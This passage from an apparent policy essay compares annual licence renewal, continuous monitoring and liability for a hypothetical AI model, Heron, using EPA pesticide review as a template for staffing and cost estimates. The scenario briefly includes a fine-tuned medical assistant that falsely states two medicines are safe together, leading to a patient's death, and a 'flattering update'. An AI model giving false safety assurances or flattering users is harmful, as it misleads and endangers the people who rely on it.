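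In month 14, a patient dies after Fennick's assistant generates a false statement that two medicines are safe together. Fennick reports the death four days after learning of it, within its ten-day limit, and the regulator suspends the assistant that day. Investigators test the same question on the original Heron and on three other medical products built on it. All four responses include a question about the patient's other medicines and a warning about the combination, so the problem seems to come from Fennick's fine-tune, and the regulator takes no action against the other products. The regulator's reviewers had tested doses but not combinations of medicines, so the regulator shares the blame and the certificate doesn't protect Fennick from a lawsuit by the patient's family.

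Tarn releases Heron 2 in month 16 and gives customers 60 days' notice that it will retire the original. Fennick retrains its assistant on Heron 2, adds tests for combinations of medicines and gets a new certificate. Tarn switches Heron off in month 18. If a developer lost interest in an old model without formally retiring it, the certificate would end when the developer stopped paying the annual fee. EPA ended a batch of pesticide registrations this way in October 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Cancels Pesticide Registrations Over Unpaid Maintenance Fees*.

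The whole process costs about $3.3 million, and the two full reviews account for 90% of it. Checking small changes is cheap, so the number of full reviews largely determines whether a regulator could afford the scheme.

### How many models one office could review

EPA had about 103 people working on registration review in fiscal 2025. That works out to roughly three staff-years per decision at its long-run pace of about 35 decisions a year, or five and a half at its pace since 2022 of about 19. These figures are rough because staffing has changed over time and EPA left many of the hardest cases until last. To review 799 cases every 15 years, EPA would have to decide about 53 a year, so it was always likely to fall behind.

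New pesticides arrive at about the same rate as frontier AI models. EPA approved 253 new active ingredients in the 15 years to September 2022, or about 17 a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 14 to 16 new models a year trained with at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run. But Heron's next review comes after one year, compared with 15 for a pesticide. A model that lasts two years needs a full review at release and another a year later.

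The workload depends heavily on which models the regulator includes. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations, the threshold in New York's RAISE Act, by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. That is about 57 new models a year. Analytics Drift reports 95 notable models of all sizes in 2025, which was fewer than in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

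There are far more derivatives. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with 180 to 210 more added daily in the first seven months of 2026. Alibaba reported a higher total a year earlier, so it and Hugging Face probably count differently. Most derivatives get little use. Across Hugging Face, 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

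| Models that get full reviews | New models a year | Full reviews a year | Teams of EPA's size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run | 14–16 | 28–32 | 0.8–1.7 |
| Above 10^26 operations, 2027–2029 average | 57 | 114 | 3–6 |
| All notable models | 95 | 190 | 5–10 |
| Top 1.5% of new Qwen derivatives, reviewed once | about 1,070 | 1,070 | 31–56 |
| All new Qwen derivatives, reviewed once | about 71,000 | 71,000 | 2,000–3,700 |

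A team of EPA's size, working at EPA's long-run pace, could therefore just about handle the models near the frontier. Full reviews of even just the notable base models would require five to ten such teams, and reviewing every derivative would be infeasible.

The regulator wants to find the most capable models, but computing power is only a rough guide to capability because, according to Epoch AI, newer models can reach the same scores with less of it. A short screening test for dangerous abilities would be better. Screening 95 notable models at one staff-week each would occupy about two people for a year, and only the models that crossed the test's threshold would need a full review.

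But if that threshold stayed fixed, more models would cross it every year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. By Heron's first renewal, people could probably download a model about as good at hacking as Heron had been at release. Restricting that ability in Heron would then protect the public less, so the regulator could shorten the hacking tests at renewal and use the time to test newer abilities.

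If the regulator did 30 full reviews a year, each taking 80 staff-weeks like Heron's, it would need 53 people working 45 weeks a year. Small changes would need far fewer. In fiscal 2025, EPA completed 4,905 notifications and minor or fast-track amendments with about 32 staff, who also did other work. That is about 150 per person, so ten people could handle 1,500 notices about AI models. Another 27 could review 200 products like Fennick's, two could do the screening, and 15 could work only on urgent cases, so that scheduled reviews didn't lose staff to them.

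The total is 107 people, close to the number EPA has on registration review. The work would cost about $77 million a year, including computing and a set of ten software flaws. If full reviews took as much labour as EPA's do, the office would need 142 to 216 people. It might also struggle to keep its staff, as EPA's pesticide office hired 87 people in fiscal 2025 and lost 98.

### The same events under monitoring or liability

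One alternative scheme would keep the review at release, the notices, the incident reports and the power to suspend, but certificates would never expire. Salvador's proposal and the European Commission's plan for most pesticides both work roughly like this. To impose a lasting restriction, the regulator would have to start a case and prove it. Another alternative would have no certificates and would leave injured people to sue.

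| Event | Continuous monitoring, no renewal | Liability alone |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The same review | No required tests; Heron launches eight weeks earlier |
| New instructions | The same one-day check | Tarn tests as much as it thinks prudent |
| Flattering update | Live complaint counts might reveal it sooner | Few users could prove a loss |
| Fennick's fine-tune | The same product review | Fennick decides what to test |
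| New hacking ability | The feature goes off, but returns after 41 days unless the regulator proves its case | Nobody can claim damages until an attack |
| Death | The same suspension | The family can sue, and Fennick decides whether to withdraw the product |
| Successor | Heron can stay in service indefinitely | Heron can stay in service indefinitely |

Monitoring would be cheaper than annual renewal. If nobody had discovered the hacking ability, the renewal in month 12 would have cost $1.5 million for a model with six months left. Dropping 15 renewals a year would save the regulator $22.5 million and free 27 people to watch for sudden changes in complaints or in how customers use each model. They would probably notice some problems months before an annual review.

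Renewal does better in month 9 because Tarn has to persuade the regulator before it can restore the feature. A monitoring scheme could adopt the same rule, which would remove much of the difference, but it couldn't easily replace the obligation to test models on a schedule. The university researchers happened to test Heron. If they had chosen another model, the annual review would have applied their method to Heron within three months, whereas a busy monitoring office might never have tried it. The case for renewal therefore depends on how much one trusts officials to test an apparently safe model without a deadline. EPA's record gives little reason for confidence, although a well-staffed monitoring office might do better.

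Liability works best for the patient's family, since neither form of regulation would compensate them. It would also apply to the thousands of small companies whose fine-tunes no official will ever examine, and it gives them a reason to test for harms that aren't on any regulator's list. Fennick might have checked combinations of medicines if its insurer had required it.

Lawsuits are slow, though. Durnell's case against Monsanto took seven years, more than four times as long as Heron's whole time in service. Lawsuits are also least effective against the worst harms. Someone who used Heron to shut down a region's hospitals could cause more damage than Tarn could pay for, and the victims would have to show that the attacker used Heron and not some other model.
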